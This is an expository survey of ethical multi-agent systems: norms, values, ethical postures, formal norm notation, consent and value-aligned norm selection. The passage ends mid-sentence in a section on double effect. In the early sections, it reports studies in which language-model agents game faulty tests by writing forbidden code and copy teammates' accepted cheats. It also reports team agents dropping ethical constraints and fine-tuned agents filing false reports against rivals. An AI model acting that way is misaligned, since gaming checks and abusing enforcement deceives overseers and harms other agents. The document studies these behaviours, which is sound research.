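# Ethical multi-agent systems: modelling ethical principles, verifying them, and negotiating them

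## What an ethical multi-agent system is

A multi-agent system is a group of software systems or robots, called agents, that act on behalf of people or organisations and whose actions affect one another. Researchers on ethical multi-agent systems study how people can specify, check and revise such a system so that it respects their values, even though those values differ from person to person. The field grew out of about three decades of work on agents with explicit goals and rules, and it now includes agents that run on large language models.

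A phone call in a library illustrates the parts of an ethical multi-agent system. Someone is reading there when a relative calls with urgent news, and the agent on the reader's phone must either ring or keep silent. *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh, 2022) simulates choices like this one. The reader (the callee), the caller, the person at the next desk and the library, which has an interest in quiet, are all stakeholders because they have something at stake in the choice. The callee and the caller are also principals because they act in the system, here with the help of agents. The neighbour becomes a principal too by scowling, which is a small sanction. The library is a stakeholder but not a principal, as long as it takes no part in the exchange.

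A norm states what one party may legitimately expect of another. Two norms conflict here. One is that phones stay silent in a library, and the other is that an agent rings for an urgent call. The norms reflect values, which are the things stakeholders consider important, such as a relative's safety or being left in peace. Agrawal and colleagues assigned payoffs to the people involved, and the last row below shows the total for a call from a family member.

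| | Urgent call, ring | Urgent call, silent | Casual call, ring | Casual call, silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callee | +1.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Caller | +1.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Neighbour | −1.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| Sum | +1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |

An agent that chooses the action with the highest total payoff rings for the urgent call. If a second reader with the same payoffs as the first sits nearby, the totals become 0 for ringing and +0.5 for silence, so the agent should now stay silent. These payoffs are assumed rather than measured, but the right act changed even though the agent, its owner and the call stayed the same.

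### From the agent's act to the system

Most work on machine ethics had started from a single agent that compares its options and picks the most ethical one. Chopra and Singh (2018), in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, thought this was an unproductive place to start, for three reasons. Popular puzzles in the field, such as the trolley problem (let five people die, or save them by killing one), offer only bad options. Philosophers have found many ethical principles useful, but the principles are incompatible with one another. And no agent can compute all the consequences of its actions. Chopra and Singh proposed asking instead whether the system in which the agent acts is ethical.

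Their example is Jean Valjean, who in Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables* steals a loaf of bread to feed his sister's family. Stealing is wrong, and so is letting the family starve when he could prevent it. Chopra and Singh fault the French society of the novel, rather than Valjean, for leaving him no good choice. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (Sileno and Zurek, 2026) provides a formal counterpart. The norms in force define a set of acceptable actions in each situation, and if that set is empty, the norms contain an unresolved conflict. Valjean's set is empty if feeding one's family counts as a norm alongside the ban on theft.

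This view seems right about what needs to change. Better reasoning would not have given Valjean a good option, but poor relief would have. The view is less useful to Valjean, because he has to act that evening. Not every hard choice comes from a badly designed society, either. In the library, somebody loses whichever norm prevails, unless the library changes the options, for instance by opening a lobby for urgent calls. So we still have to ask how a single agent should choose, as well as how its society should be designed.

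Experiments on language-model agents now provide some evidence that the second question matters. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by writing code their instructions forbade. Of 68 agents that worked in teams but had no teammates' work to look at yet, 4 cheated. Of 68 that worked alone but read one extra sentence, stating that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 cheated. When agents saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the team's shared record, 94% of them cheated too. The response also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

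*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model on 12 business tasks. On the consultancy tasks, human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams scored the single agents' proposals at 0.72 for ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the teams' proposals at 0.38. Managers had split the work into narrow pieces and lost the ethical constraints in the process, and agents stopped emailing colleagues that raised concerns. With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed on the consultancy tasks but persisted in full on a news-recommendation task. GPT models showed the gap only in some scenarios. Agents that behave ethically on their own therefore sometimes form an ethical system, but this can't be assumed without testing the system as a whole.

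### Regulation and regimentation

An ethical multi-agent system is a sociotechnical system, made up of people and organisations and the agents, data and devices through which they interact. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) describes such a system as a "microsociety". Its designers can shape conduct by stating norms and leaving agents to comply, which is called regulation, or by building the constraint into the system itself, which is called regimentation. A library regulates when it puts up a sign asking for silence. It would be regimenting if it could force every phone in the building into silent mode, which would also make people miss urgent calls.

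Real designs mix the two. Chopra and Singh sketch a system for driverless cars in which a norm prohibits owners from running a car without a certificate of roadworthiness. The manufacturer also commits to installing a device that safely disables the car after an hour of uncertified driving, though the owner may override it by declaring an emergency.

One reason to let agents violate norms is that some violations are justified. Dignum and Dignum (2025) argue in *Agentifying Agentic AI* that we can see how important a norm is from when people decide to break it. People accept that a man will speed to get his partner to hospital when she is about to give birth, and a set of hard constraints would not capture this. The library simulation also allows for justified violations. An agent can give its reasons for ringing, and if the neighbour's agent accepts them, the neighbour's payoff rises from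 −1 to +1. In *PAVE*, Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) tried to get language-model agents in simulated traffic to judge when a violation is justified. Each agent scores the situation from 1 to 100 by asking whether compliance would cause real harm, whether the violation is the smallest that would work, and whether a lawful act would achieve the same result. If the score is below a threshold that depends on the agent's character, the agent must comply. For example, an agent fleeing a fire may cross against a red light but may not take an unattended bicycle.

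Regulating agents requires enforcement, which agents can exploit. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let competing agents report one another for breaking norms, and removed any agent that was reported. Half of the agents ran on models they had fine-tuned on bad advice or insecure code, neither of which concerned reporting. These agents filed false reports against rivals, and in two of the three simulated settings the scheme removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. Another scheme, which tracked each agent's reliability over time and punished repeated abuse more heavily, halved the rate of wrongful removals while catching as many offenders.

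Regimentation avoids much of this. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes a team of agents in which the checking roles have access to different information, and the system enforces the separation instead of relying on the agents to respect it. But the designers of a regimented system have to foresee the emergencies themselves. Chopra and Singh add that regimentation leaves the standard of correct behaviour implicit, so people can hardly dispute it.

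### Ethical postures

When people's values conflict, someone has to decide how much each person's preferences count. In *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*, Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020) call a rule for deciding this an "ethical posture" and apply the term at two levels. An individual posture governs how one agent responds to the value preferences of the people its actions affect. The three kinds of agent in the library simulation amount to individual postures. Selfish agents weigh only their own user's payoff, considerate agents weigh only other people's, and pragmatic agents weigh everyone's equally. For the casual call, a selfish agent rings, while considerate and pragmatic agents stay silent.

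A systemic posture governs how designers take stakeholders' preferences into account when specifying the whole system. Under utilitarianism, they choose the option with the greatest total welfare, however unevenly it is distributed. Under egalitarianism, they choose the option with the least disparity between stakeholders. Under maximin, they choose the option that leaves the worst-off stakeholder as well off as possible.

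Maximin and egalitarianism are easy to confuse. In the lecture slides *Engineering Ethical Multiagent Systems*, Singh links maximin to the philosopher John Rawls and describes it as reducing the difference between the best and worst outcomes, which is closer to egalitarianism. The two principles give different results for the casual call. The gap between best-off and worst-off is 1.5 whether the phone rings or not, so a rule based only on the gap favours neither option, while maximin favours silence because the worst payoff is then −0.5 rather than −1. For the urgent call, the worst payoff is −1 either way, so an agent using maximin needs a further rule to break the tie.

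The two levels can also conflict. Murukannaiah and colleagues allow that a principal who joins a system may hold a different posture and different value preferences from those its designers had in mind, so an egalitarian library can include a selfish agent.

### The 2020 agenda

Murukannaiah and colleagues turned this picture into a research programme with three themes (model, analysis and elicitation) and two questions under each.

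Modelling an ethical multi-agent system raises two questions. The first, representation, is what language can describe a sociotechnical system and its agents, including when a norm applies, how strong it is and what follows if someone breaks it. The second, decision making, is how an agent can act for its user while also weighing the value preferences of other principals and the norms of the system. Dignum and Dignum found in 2025 that most agents built on language models operate without explicit norms or institutions, and that their designers expect the model to have learned these in training. The basic question of how to represent norms is therefore still open for those systems.

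Analysis consists of verification and simulation. Verification means proving that a specification meets its stakeholders' requirements under a given systemic posture. It might show, for example, that a phone agent always puts safety ahead of privacy. The usual methods need adapting because any norm can be broken and because value preferences cannot in general be treated as the expected utilities of game theory. Simulation lets stakeholders see what happens when particular kinds of people use the system. For a user who travels a lot and sits in meetings, an agent that always favours safety would ring loudly more often than a balanced one, deviate more from the norms and draw more sanctions.

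Elicitation covers learning, in which an agent finds out what its user values, and negotiation, in which stakeholders with conflicting requirements arrive at a specification they can all accept. According to the agenda, asking people directly is unlikely to work, since answers to hypothetical moral questions have not predicted what people do. Preferences also shift with context. For example, Charlie, who is visually impaired, puts safety before privacy when he travels by having his agent send pictures of his surroundings to friends, but he has no reason to give up that privacy when a trusted friend is with him. In negotiation, each offer would be a complete specification of the system, which the other stakeholders could accept, reject or answer with a counteroffer.

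Later work also focused on the system. *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (2020) distinguishes "micro ethics", which concerns how agents act given the norms, from "macro ethics", which concerns what norms should regulate a system. *Macro Ethics for Governing Equitable Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022) calls for systematic ways to apply a wider range of ethical principles when norms conflict or when someone has misjudged the values at stake.

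### Are a system's norms its ethics?

Chopra and Singh also claim that the norms of a sociotechnical system are its "objective ethics". By "objective" they mean only that norms should be clear enough for people to determine whether someone has broken them, and that they give an agent something definite to act on. They point out that driving schools train pupils to keep their hands on the wheel and leave the phone alone, rather than to resolve grand dilemmas.

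The obvious objection is that unjust societies also have norms, often very clear ones, such as the detailed laws that governed slavery. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Chopra and Singh's own reading of Hugo. The ban on theft was a norm of Valjean's society, and if a society's norms were the whole of its ethics, we would have no ethical basis for faulting that society.

They reply with a definition that does not mention norms. A system S is ethical at time t, judged by a set of values V, exactly when its outcomes align with V. Norms are a means to those outcomes, and stakeholders can find them inadequate. A car maker that listens to passengers' conversations to target advertisements may violate no norm and still not meet the definition, if the passengers value privacy. The remedy is governance, in which stakeholders continually work to align norms and values. They design norms, observe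 how principals behave under them, and adapt the norms in response.

Chopra and Singh describe a hypothetical lender whose algorithm uses no racial criterion and complies with every fair-lending norm, yet rejects creditworthy black applicants. The regulator calls the lender to account and finds it blameless. The regulator can then rewrite the non-discrimination norms to close the loophole and require lenders to report their outcomes every quarter. The example counters the objection that "objective ethics" puts norms beyond criticism, but only for a case where the regulator already holds the right value and the norms fall short of it.

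Under this definition, a slave society that runs as the slaveholders wish is ethical when judged by their values. Singh's slides label the definition "relativist". Chopra and Singh explicitly allow a society to be judged by another's values, but they also allow that two systems may each be ethical by its own values and unethical by the other's, and the definition does not settle that disagreement.

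A stronger response is to ask whose values V includes. The 2020 agenda defines a stakeholder as anyone with an interest in how the system runs, whether or not they have a say in it, so enslaved people qualify. Chopra and Singh treat asking whether anyone has been left out as part of good design. Obedience would not be evidence that everyone had been included because, as Sileno and Zurek observe, an agent can follow norms it does not endorse. Once V includes the enslaved people's values, the outcomes no longer align with all of V. This rules out the many unjust systems that look acceptable only because someone's values were left out.

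Even when everyone counts, someone must still decide how much, and a majority with bad values can outvote or outweigh the people it harms. Sileno and Zurek warn that majority mechanisms tend to suppress minority voices. They would add duties to hear and protect those who suffer from a policy, though they leave the formal treatment of both duties to future work. A maximin approach would also protect the worst-off, but adopting it means taking a moral position that the majority may not share. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, raises the same difficulty against the proposal to align AI with whatever principles a fair process produces, because the dispute then moves from finding the right values to defining a fair process. Governance can correct norms that conflict with a community's values, and it can expose values that survived only because nobody consulted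 the people they harmed. But anyone who holds that slavery would be wrong even if every stakeholder had come to accept it needs an argument that the definition does not provide.

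## Writing norms formally and linking them to values

"Physicians must not disclose patients' information" is clear enough for a hospital noticeboard. A program also needs to know to whom the physician owes this, when it applies and what counts as breaking it. Singh, in *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, developed a model of norms that supplies these details, and Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues (2021), in *Nova*, write it as

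t(subject, object, antecedent, consequent)

The type t is c for a commitment, p for a prohibition or a for an authorization. The subject is the party whose conduct the norm concerns, and the object is the other party in the relationship. The antecedent is the condition that activates the norm, and the consequent is what the subject must, must not or may bring about. Here is one hospital norm of each type, with the names slightly shortened.

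| Norm | Meaning | A violation occurs when | Who answers to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| c(physician, hospital, true, treat) | The physician is committed to treating patients | Treatment fails to happen | Physician to hospital |
| p(physician, hospital, true, disclose) | The physician must not disclose patients' information | Disclosure happens | Physician to hospital |
| a(officer, hospital, case, access) | A government officer who presents a case may see a patient's information | The officer cannot get access | Hospital to officer |

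A norm starts out *conditional* unless its antecedent already holds. The officer's authorization is conditional until the agency presents a case, when it becomes *detached*, or in force. If a deadline for presenting the case passes first, the norm has *expired* and nobody owes anything under it. The physician's two norms have "true" as their antecedent, so they are detached from the start and can never expire. A detached commitment is *satisfied* if its consequent comes about and *violated* if it never does. For a prohibition, these outcomes are reversed. A commitment or an authorization can also be satisfied before its antecedent holds, as when a physician who has promised to treat a patient on admission treats her in the ambulance.

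Failure to meet an obligation is hard to observe without a deadline, because a physician who has not yet treated a patient has not yet violated anything. Aydoğan and colleagues leave explicit time out of their notation and handle deadlines with paired events, such as "presented the case in time" and its complement, "failed to present the case in time".

### Authorizations and the strength of norms

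In most formal treatments, nobody can violate a permission. Singh's course slides, *Social Computing and Decentralized AI* (2025), draw on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who defined a privilege as freedom from another party's claims. If the officer merely has permission to see the records, the hospital has no grounds for complaint when he looks, but it also does nothing wrong by keeping the records room locked. An authorization adds a duty on the party that granted it. If the officer presents a case and the records system refuses his login, the hospital has violated the authorization and must answer to him. The 2024 edition of the slides therefore makes the subject liable for a commitment or a prohibition, and the object liable for an authorization.

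Aydoğan and colleagues are not quite consistent about when an authorization is violated. Their life-cycle diagram moves it to "violated" when the consequent never occurs, which would put the hospital at fault if the officer lost interest. Elsewhere they require that the officer *cannot* act, which is the reading that makes sense. A program that follows this reading has to log failed attempts as well as successful ones.

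Norms of the same type between the same two parties can also differ in strength. Norm n is stronger than norm n′ if n is detached whenever n′ is, and n′ is satisfied whenever n is. A commitment to treat all patients is therefore stronger than a commitment to treat them in emergencies, and a commitment to treat and keep a record is stronger than one to treat. But adding a condition to the consequent weakens a prohibition, so a ban on disclosing information is stronger than a ban on disclosing it for money. Many pairs have no order. For example, a commitment to treat everyone is neither stronger nor weaker than a commitment to treat emergency patients and keep a record. An agent negotiating over norms can use the ordering to make concessions, by offering a weaker version of a norm it proposed earlier. People use SLEEC rules, a different notation that pairs conditions with required responses,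 mainly to check a rule set for conflicts.

### Accountability

The direction of a norm determines who may demand an explanation from whom. Chopra and Singh describe accountability as a relation between an account-taker, who has the standing to expect certain conduct, and an account-giver, who may have to explain departures from it. In the table above, a physician who discloses a record is accountable to the hospital. The patient is not a party to that norm and would have the same standing only under a second norm with the patient as its object.

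Computer scientists have often replaced this relation with something easier to build, such as traceability, the ability to establish who did what. Chopra and Singh argue that traceability is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. A patient can hold a hospital accountable for leaked records even if nobody can trace the attacker. And if Alice gets Bob to do something forbidden on her behalf, a perfect log will show Bob's action, but Alice is still accountable for the norm she broke.

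The other substitute is a penalty, which is convenient because a program can subtract it from an agent's payoff. In Chopra and Singh's example, a nurse, Don, may not give a patient, Charlie, a controlled drug without a physician's prescription, and he loses his bonus if he does. If accountability means only losing the bonus, Don is under a different norm, which lets him either follow the rule or lose the bonus and owe nobody an explanation. Suppose Charlie's heart is stopping and Don knows that no one would punish him for giving the drug. The expected penalty is zero, yet the hospital can still ask him why he did it. His answer may earn him praise, which shows that the sanction, good or bad, comes after the explanation.

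This argument counts only against models that record a violation solely as a penalty, since a hospital can demand an explanation and also withhold a bonus. The directed norm avoids that mistake by recording that Don broke the prohibition and who may question him, but it has no place for his reasons or the hospital's verdict on them. The library agents that gave their neighbours reasons for ringing were a simple attempt to model this missing part.

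### Consent

Consent can make an otherwise forbidden act legitimate. In an example from *Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo, 2022), a traveller asks to borrow a car, and the owner's consent releases the traveller from an obligation not to take it, although taking it might still be wrong for another reason. A patient's consent likewise releases a physician from an obligation not to share a record. This can be approximated in the norm notation as p(physician, hospital, not consent, disclose), but "consent" is then only a label that someone has set to true or false. In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, Singh objects that AI researchers have used consent in this uninterpreted way.

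Philosophers disagree about what counts as consent. On one account, consent is a mental act, a choice the patient makes. Renzo explains that telling the physician still matters on this account because the physician needs to know about the choice to adjust his behaviour. On the other account, as Hurtig defines it, consent is a particular communicative act. Singh adds that the act confers a power on its recipient.

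Neither account is complete. If consent is purely a state of mind, it is hard to see how unexpressed consent could change what another person may do. If consent is the utterance itself, it is not obvious how to treat a slip, such as a patient ticking the wrong box.

Under the mental account, a hospital's software agent would need to model whether the patient intended to agree, whether she was paying attention and fit to decide, and whether she had the relevant facts right. It can only estimate these, so it should store consent as a belief with some degree of confidence. Under the communicative account, it would need a record of who said what to whom, which acts the words covered and which norms they changed. This is far easier to log, but the agent would also need rules for when an apparently valid "yes" does not count as consent.

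Singh cites the legal philosopher Larry Alexander's distinction between wrongdoing, which is causing harm by acting without true mental consent, and culpability, which is acting without believing that consent exists. Suppose a heavily sedated patient signs a consent form and the agent shares her record. If the agent had no sign of the sedation, it may have done wrong without being culpable. To draw this distinction, its designers must have it represent the patient's consent separately from its own belief about that consent.

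Singh proposes combining the accounts using Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication. Valid consent would have to pass three tests. The objective test requires consent to be visible and free of coercion. The subjective test requires the consenter to be mentally fit, attentive and correctly informed, and to mean it. The practical test requires that the consent meet legal conditions such as age, and that the other party neither dominate nor mislead the consenter. A program can check a signature or a date of birth much more easily than it can check whether the consenter was attentive or dominated. Online consent usually fails on these last two points, because people accept long terms that they can't negotiate. Singh offers the scheme as a research programme whose formal semantics still have to be worked out.

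### Choosing norms by the values they promote

Aydoğan and colleagues add to this notation the reasons a hospital should want a given norm, expressed as relations between conditions and values. Obtaining consent *promotes* privacy, for instance, and another condition might *demote* it. A third relation compares two conditions with respect to one value. Written consent is better than verbal consent for privacy because it stays on record, but worse for patient safety because it takes longer to get in an emergency.

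Sileno and Zurek treat norms as constraints, which an action either meets or breaks, and values as objectives, which an action can serve to varying degrees. An agent then searches the actions that the norms allow for the one that best serves its values. A badly chosen norm can rule out the actions that would serve those values most, so someone has to choose the norms with the values in mind.

Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, turned that choice into an optimisation problem. A regulator starts with a list of candidate norms, a ranking of values and a number between −1 and 1 for how far each norm promotes or demotes each value. Every value also gets a utility, equal to a random number between 0 and 1 plus the utilities of the values ranked immediately below it. The value support of a norm is then

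support(i) = Σ over values v of promotion(i, v) × utility(v)

For each candidate norm i, the variable xᵢ is 1 if the regulator enacts it and 0 if not. In outline, the linear program is:

- maximise w₁ × (candidate norms represented) − w₂ × (cost) + w₃ × (Σ xᵢ × support(i)), with each term rescaled and the weights summing to 1;
- subject to xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever two norms are incompatible or interchangeable, or one is a more general version of the other;
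- never enact all the special cases of a general norm together;
- keep the total cost within the budget.

The example is border control at an airport, in a society that ranks free movement above safety. Setting both random numbers to 0.5 gives safety a utility of 0.5 and free movement a utility of 1. Only value support counts (w₃ = 1).

| Candidate norm | Free movement (1.0) | Safety (0.5) | Value support |
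|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone may cross without further steps | +1 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Everyone must register a passport | −1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Everyone must fill in a form | −1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Locals must fill in a form | −1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Visitors must fill in a form | −1 | +1 | −0.5 |

The best choice is to enact the first norm alone, for a total of +0.5. Serramia and colleagues instead report that the solver recommends free crossing plus a form for locals (or, equally good, a form for visitors). That combination totals 0, and it wins only if the solver counts only what norms promote, which gives it 1.5. The formula also rescales value support by dividing it by the sum over all the candidates. Here that sum is −1.5, and dividing by a negative number reverses the ranking. A solver that followed the printed formula exactly would therefore recommend passport registration plus a form, even though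 the society puts free movement first. The list of conflicts also has a gap, because it treats free crossing as incompatible with a form for everyone but compatible with a form for locals.

These errors can be fixed, and the general method still holds. But they appear in an example with five norms and two values, which is small enough to check by hand. In the paper's experiments, a standard solver handled up to 5,000 norms, and even the hardest class of problems took 280 seconds on average. Adding values made little difference to the time. Serramia and colleagues suggest applying the method to the French website Parlement et Citoyens, which had collected 1,411 proposed articles of law by November 2017. With a list that long, a wrong sign would be hard to notice from the output.

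### Judging a norm by the states it leads to

The 2018 program takes the promotion numbers as given. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, compute them from what happens once a norm is in force. They describe the world as a set of states and the actions that lead from one to the next. A value is a preference over those states: for each pair, a number from −1 to 1 gives how much better or worse the second state is than the first, according to a particular person and with respect to that value. A norm changes where actions lead. Under a 20% income tax, for example, being paid leaves a worker richer by 80% of the salary instead of all of it. The alignment of norm n with value v is the average change in preference per step:

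alignment(n, v) = (sum of preference changes over every step of every path) ÷ (total number of steps)

A positive result means the norm tends to move the world towards states the person prefers. If there are too many paths to count, a random sample is enough.

Sierra and colleagues tested this on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each gain 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect, while a lone defector gains 9 and the other player nothing. They compared three norms: no tax, a tax of one third on all gains, and an incremental tax that takes 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9. They defined the value, equality, in four ways. Under the strictest definition, an outcome is better when the gap between the players' total gains is smaller relative to the larger total. Under the definition at the other extreme, a player cares only about his own gain.

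To see how the strict definition works, suppose both players cooperate in one round and one defects against the other in the next. Without tax, the totals go from 6 and 6 to 6 and 15, a relative gap of 0.60. The one-third tax reduces the final totals to 4 and 10, but the gap stays at 0.60 because the tax shrinks both by the same proportion. Under the incremental tax they are 3 and 7, and the gap falls to 0.57. In simulations where the first player always cooperated and the second chose at random, the strict definition therefore ranked the incremental tax first. The definition based only on one's own gain ranked it last, and the two definitions in between ranked all three norms equal. People who all say they value equality could therefore disagree about every one of these taxes. It is also doubtful that a preference for one's own gain, whatever happens to equality, is a definition of equality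 at all, but the formalism allows it.

A larger weakness is that the measure holds behaviour fixed. Sierra and colleagues had the players choose at random from set options, and they acknowledge that treating all transitions as equally likely is unrealistic. Under the incremental tax, which scores best on equality, two cooperators keep 3 each, the same as two defectors. The tax therefore removes the joint benefit of cooperating, and real players might well respond to that. A measure that ignores such responses will misjudge any norm that works mainly by changing what people choose to do.

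The choice of averaging method also affects the result. The original formula averages over all steps at once, while *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) averages within each path first and then across paths. If one path has a single step worth +1 and another has three steps worth 0, the original formula gives 0.25 and the later one gives 0.5.

### Deriving promotion from judgements of actions

*Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, a position paper, shares the view behind Sierra's measure: its central claim about norms is that they are moral only to the extent that their effects agree with people's values. Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, start from actions instead. For each value they ask how praiseworthy it is to perform an action (α⁺) and how praiseworthy it is to skip it (α⁻), both on a scale from −1 to 1. Performing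 and skipping can't both be praiseworthy, or both blameworthy, with respect to the same value. The degree to which a norm promotes the value follows from these two judgements:

- obliging the action: (α⁺ − α⁻) ÷ 2
- prohibiting it: the same number with the opposite sign
- permitting it: the number for obliging it, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that the regulator chooses

This removes some room for error, because nobody can now enter numbers under which obliging and prohibiting the same action both promote a value. The worked example concerns agents that find litter in their path. Civility ranks above timeliness, with weights of 2 and 1 respectively, and the factor for permissions is 1.

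| Candidate norm | Promotes civility | Promotes timeliness | Score, civility first | Score, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must clean up litter in the way | +0.4 | −0.5 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Must clean up all litter in sight | +0.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| May kick litter aside | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Cleaning up litter in the way gets the highest score, 0.4 × 2 − 0.5 = 0.3. The last column is not in the paper, but it applies the paper's rule that equally ranked values each get a weight of 1. Permission to kick litter aside then scores higher than both duties to clean, although only the ranking of two values has changed and the judgements about each action are the same.

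Serramia and colleagues also applied the method to real data from the 2017 European Values Study, to assess whether Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic should permit justified divorce and adoption by same-sex couples. The two values were religion, weighted by the share of respondents who called religion important in their lives, and permissiveness, weighted by the remaining share. Permitting adoption scored +0.56 for Sweden and −0.62 for Albania. The method recommends that Albania prohibit both adoption by same-sex couples and justified divorce. It measures agreement with the values of those surveyed, and the couples whom the ban would harm count only as a small part of the sample.

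For the Czech Republic, permitting adoption won by just 0.07. Religious respondents, weighted 0.22, judged it at −0.09, and the others, weighted 0.78, judged it at +0.12. These judgements came from a five-point question about whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, not about adoption law. The recommendation would have been a ban if the non-religious respondents' average answer had been about a fifth of a point less favourable.

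### Where the numbers come from, and what happens when they are wrong

The promotion numbers have come from a regulator's judgement, preferences over states that a modeller wrote down, and survey questions standing in for moral ones. Researchers are also trying to learn them, as in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026). No agreed scale exists to check any of these numbers against. In *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) observed that nobody had proposed a foundational computational model of values, and offered one. Data on what people commonly do can also mislead. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that a system needs to learn norms from practices that are actually normative, so that it does not mistake a passing trend for a norm.

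Serramia and colleagues included a random part in the utilities of their 2018 program to avoid ties. They acknowledge that this leaves the order of unrelated values to chance. If a society has no view on whether privacy matters more than transparency, the random part decides which counts for more. A regulator who ran the program twice could therefore get two different sets of norms, each labelled optimal.

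Adding up the numbers causes a different problem, even if every number is right. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, who developed the method, warn in *Value-aligned AI* that many "mediocre" norms can together outscore one that promotes what people care about most. Suppose privacy has a weight of 3 and convenience a weight of 1. A norm that fully protects privacy scores 3, and four norms that each make life more convenient together score 4. If the privacy norm is incompatible with the other four, the program drops it.

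They now prefer a method without numbers. The regulator only has to label which values each norm promotes. The method ranks norms by the most preferred values they promote, then ranks sets of norms by comparing their highest-ranked members first, so the privacy norm outranks any number of convenience norms. Labels are easier to supply than degrees, though they can still be wrong. In the paper's airport example, obligatory passport checks are labelled as promoting free movement and open passage as promoting safety, which is presumably the wrong way round.

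The ranking method also has a drawback that the paper doesn't discuss. If privacy ranks just above safety and the labels record only whether a norm promotes a value, a norm that protects a trivial detail of a patient's file will take precedence over every norm that would save patients' lives. Finer labels would help, and Serramia and colleagues say that the method can accommodate them. But a regulator who wants a large gain in safety to outweigh a small loss of privacy has to state how large and how small, which requires the judgements of degree that the labels were meant to avoid.

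## Turning ethical theories into rules a program can apply

Norms chosen in advance do not cover every situation an agent meets. If the brakes of an unmanned aircraft fail on the runway, there may be no rule about where it should go, so the agent in control has to work out which bad option is the least bad. James Moor's classification of machines calls such an agent "explicitly ethical" because it reasons about right and wrong as it runs, whereas an implicitly ethical agent acts well only because its designers specified it that way. To build an explicitly ethical agent, programmers must turn an ethical theory into a calculation, which can give answers that neither they nor the people who approved it had in mind.

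### Ranking plans by their worst violation

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) gives an unmanned aircraft an *ethical policy*, a finite set of principles ranked by how bad it is to violate each. The principle Eφ means that the agent considers it unethical to cause or allow φ to be false. Eφ₁ ≥ Eφ₂ means that violating φ₁ is no worse than violating φ₂. Every principle must be ranked, but ties are allowed. For a civilian aircraft, the worst violation is harming people, followed by harming animals, damaging itself and damaging property.

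The aircraft's controller is a BDI agent, a program written in terms of explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. It normally follows plans that its programmers have already checked against the rules of the air, and it turns to the policy only when it has no plan left to try. A separate planner then proposes new routes and labels each with the principles it might violate. According to *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023), the comparison of two plans ignores the violations they share. The worse plan is the one whose worst remaining violation is more serious or, if these are equally serious, the one with more violations.

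Dennis, Fisher and colleagues work through the brake failure in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, a precursor of the 2016 paper. A higher rank means a worse violation.

| Route | What the aircraft might hit or damage (rank) | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Itself (1), runway lights (2) | 2 |
| Turn right | Itself (1), a member of staff (3) | 3 |
| Go straight on | A manned aircraft (4) | 4 |

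The agent turns left. However, the program printed in the paper numbers the same concerns in the opposite order, from 4 for the aircraft itself down to 1 for the manned aircraft. Under the paper's definition, that policy would send the aircraft straight on. This is presumably a slip in the listing, since the agent did turn left, but it shows that reversing the numbers can turn a sensible policy into a disastrous one.

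A policy of this kind records only whether a plan violates a principle, not how badly or how probably. In an emergency-landing scenario, Dennis and colleagues gave the aircraft a choice between a field with power lines and an empty public road. The policy ranks the two equally because each puts only property at risk, however much the likely damage differs. It also ranks any risk to a person, however small, as worse than any amount of property damage. The method for ranking norms by their most preferred values had the same drawback.

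The agent also depends on the planner's labels, which the programmers wrote by hand for each scenario. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) found this to be common. The case studies it surveyed either used very simple ways to gather evidence or relied on an oracle to supply the facts in a suitable form.

### Double effect as a causal model

Unlike an ethical policy, the principle of double effect, which has its roots in Catholic theology, takes account of how a harm comes about. It allows an agent to accept harm as a side effect of doing good, but not to use harm as a means. Bentzen's *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas* (2016) reduced the principle to a logical formula that a program can evaluate. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel built it into a software library alongside other ethical theories in *The HERA Approach To Morally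 Competent Robots* (2017).

In its later form, the model is a tuple ⟨A, B, C, F, I, u, W⟩:

- A, the actions available to the agent
- B, background facts, such as whether there is a fire
- C, the possible consequences
- F, the mechanisms: one equation for each consequence, giving the conditions under which it occurs, with no circular dependencies
- I, the consequences that each action intends
- u, a utility for each action, fact and consequence
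- W, the options, each of which settles what the agent does

Causation is a *but-for* test. Suppose x and y both happen. To find out whether x caused y, set x to false, cut the mechanism that would otherwise bring it about, and recalculate everything else. If y no longer happens, x was a cause of y, written x ⇝ y. An action a is then permissible if it meets five conditions:

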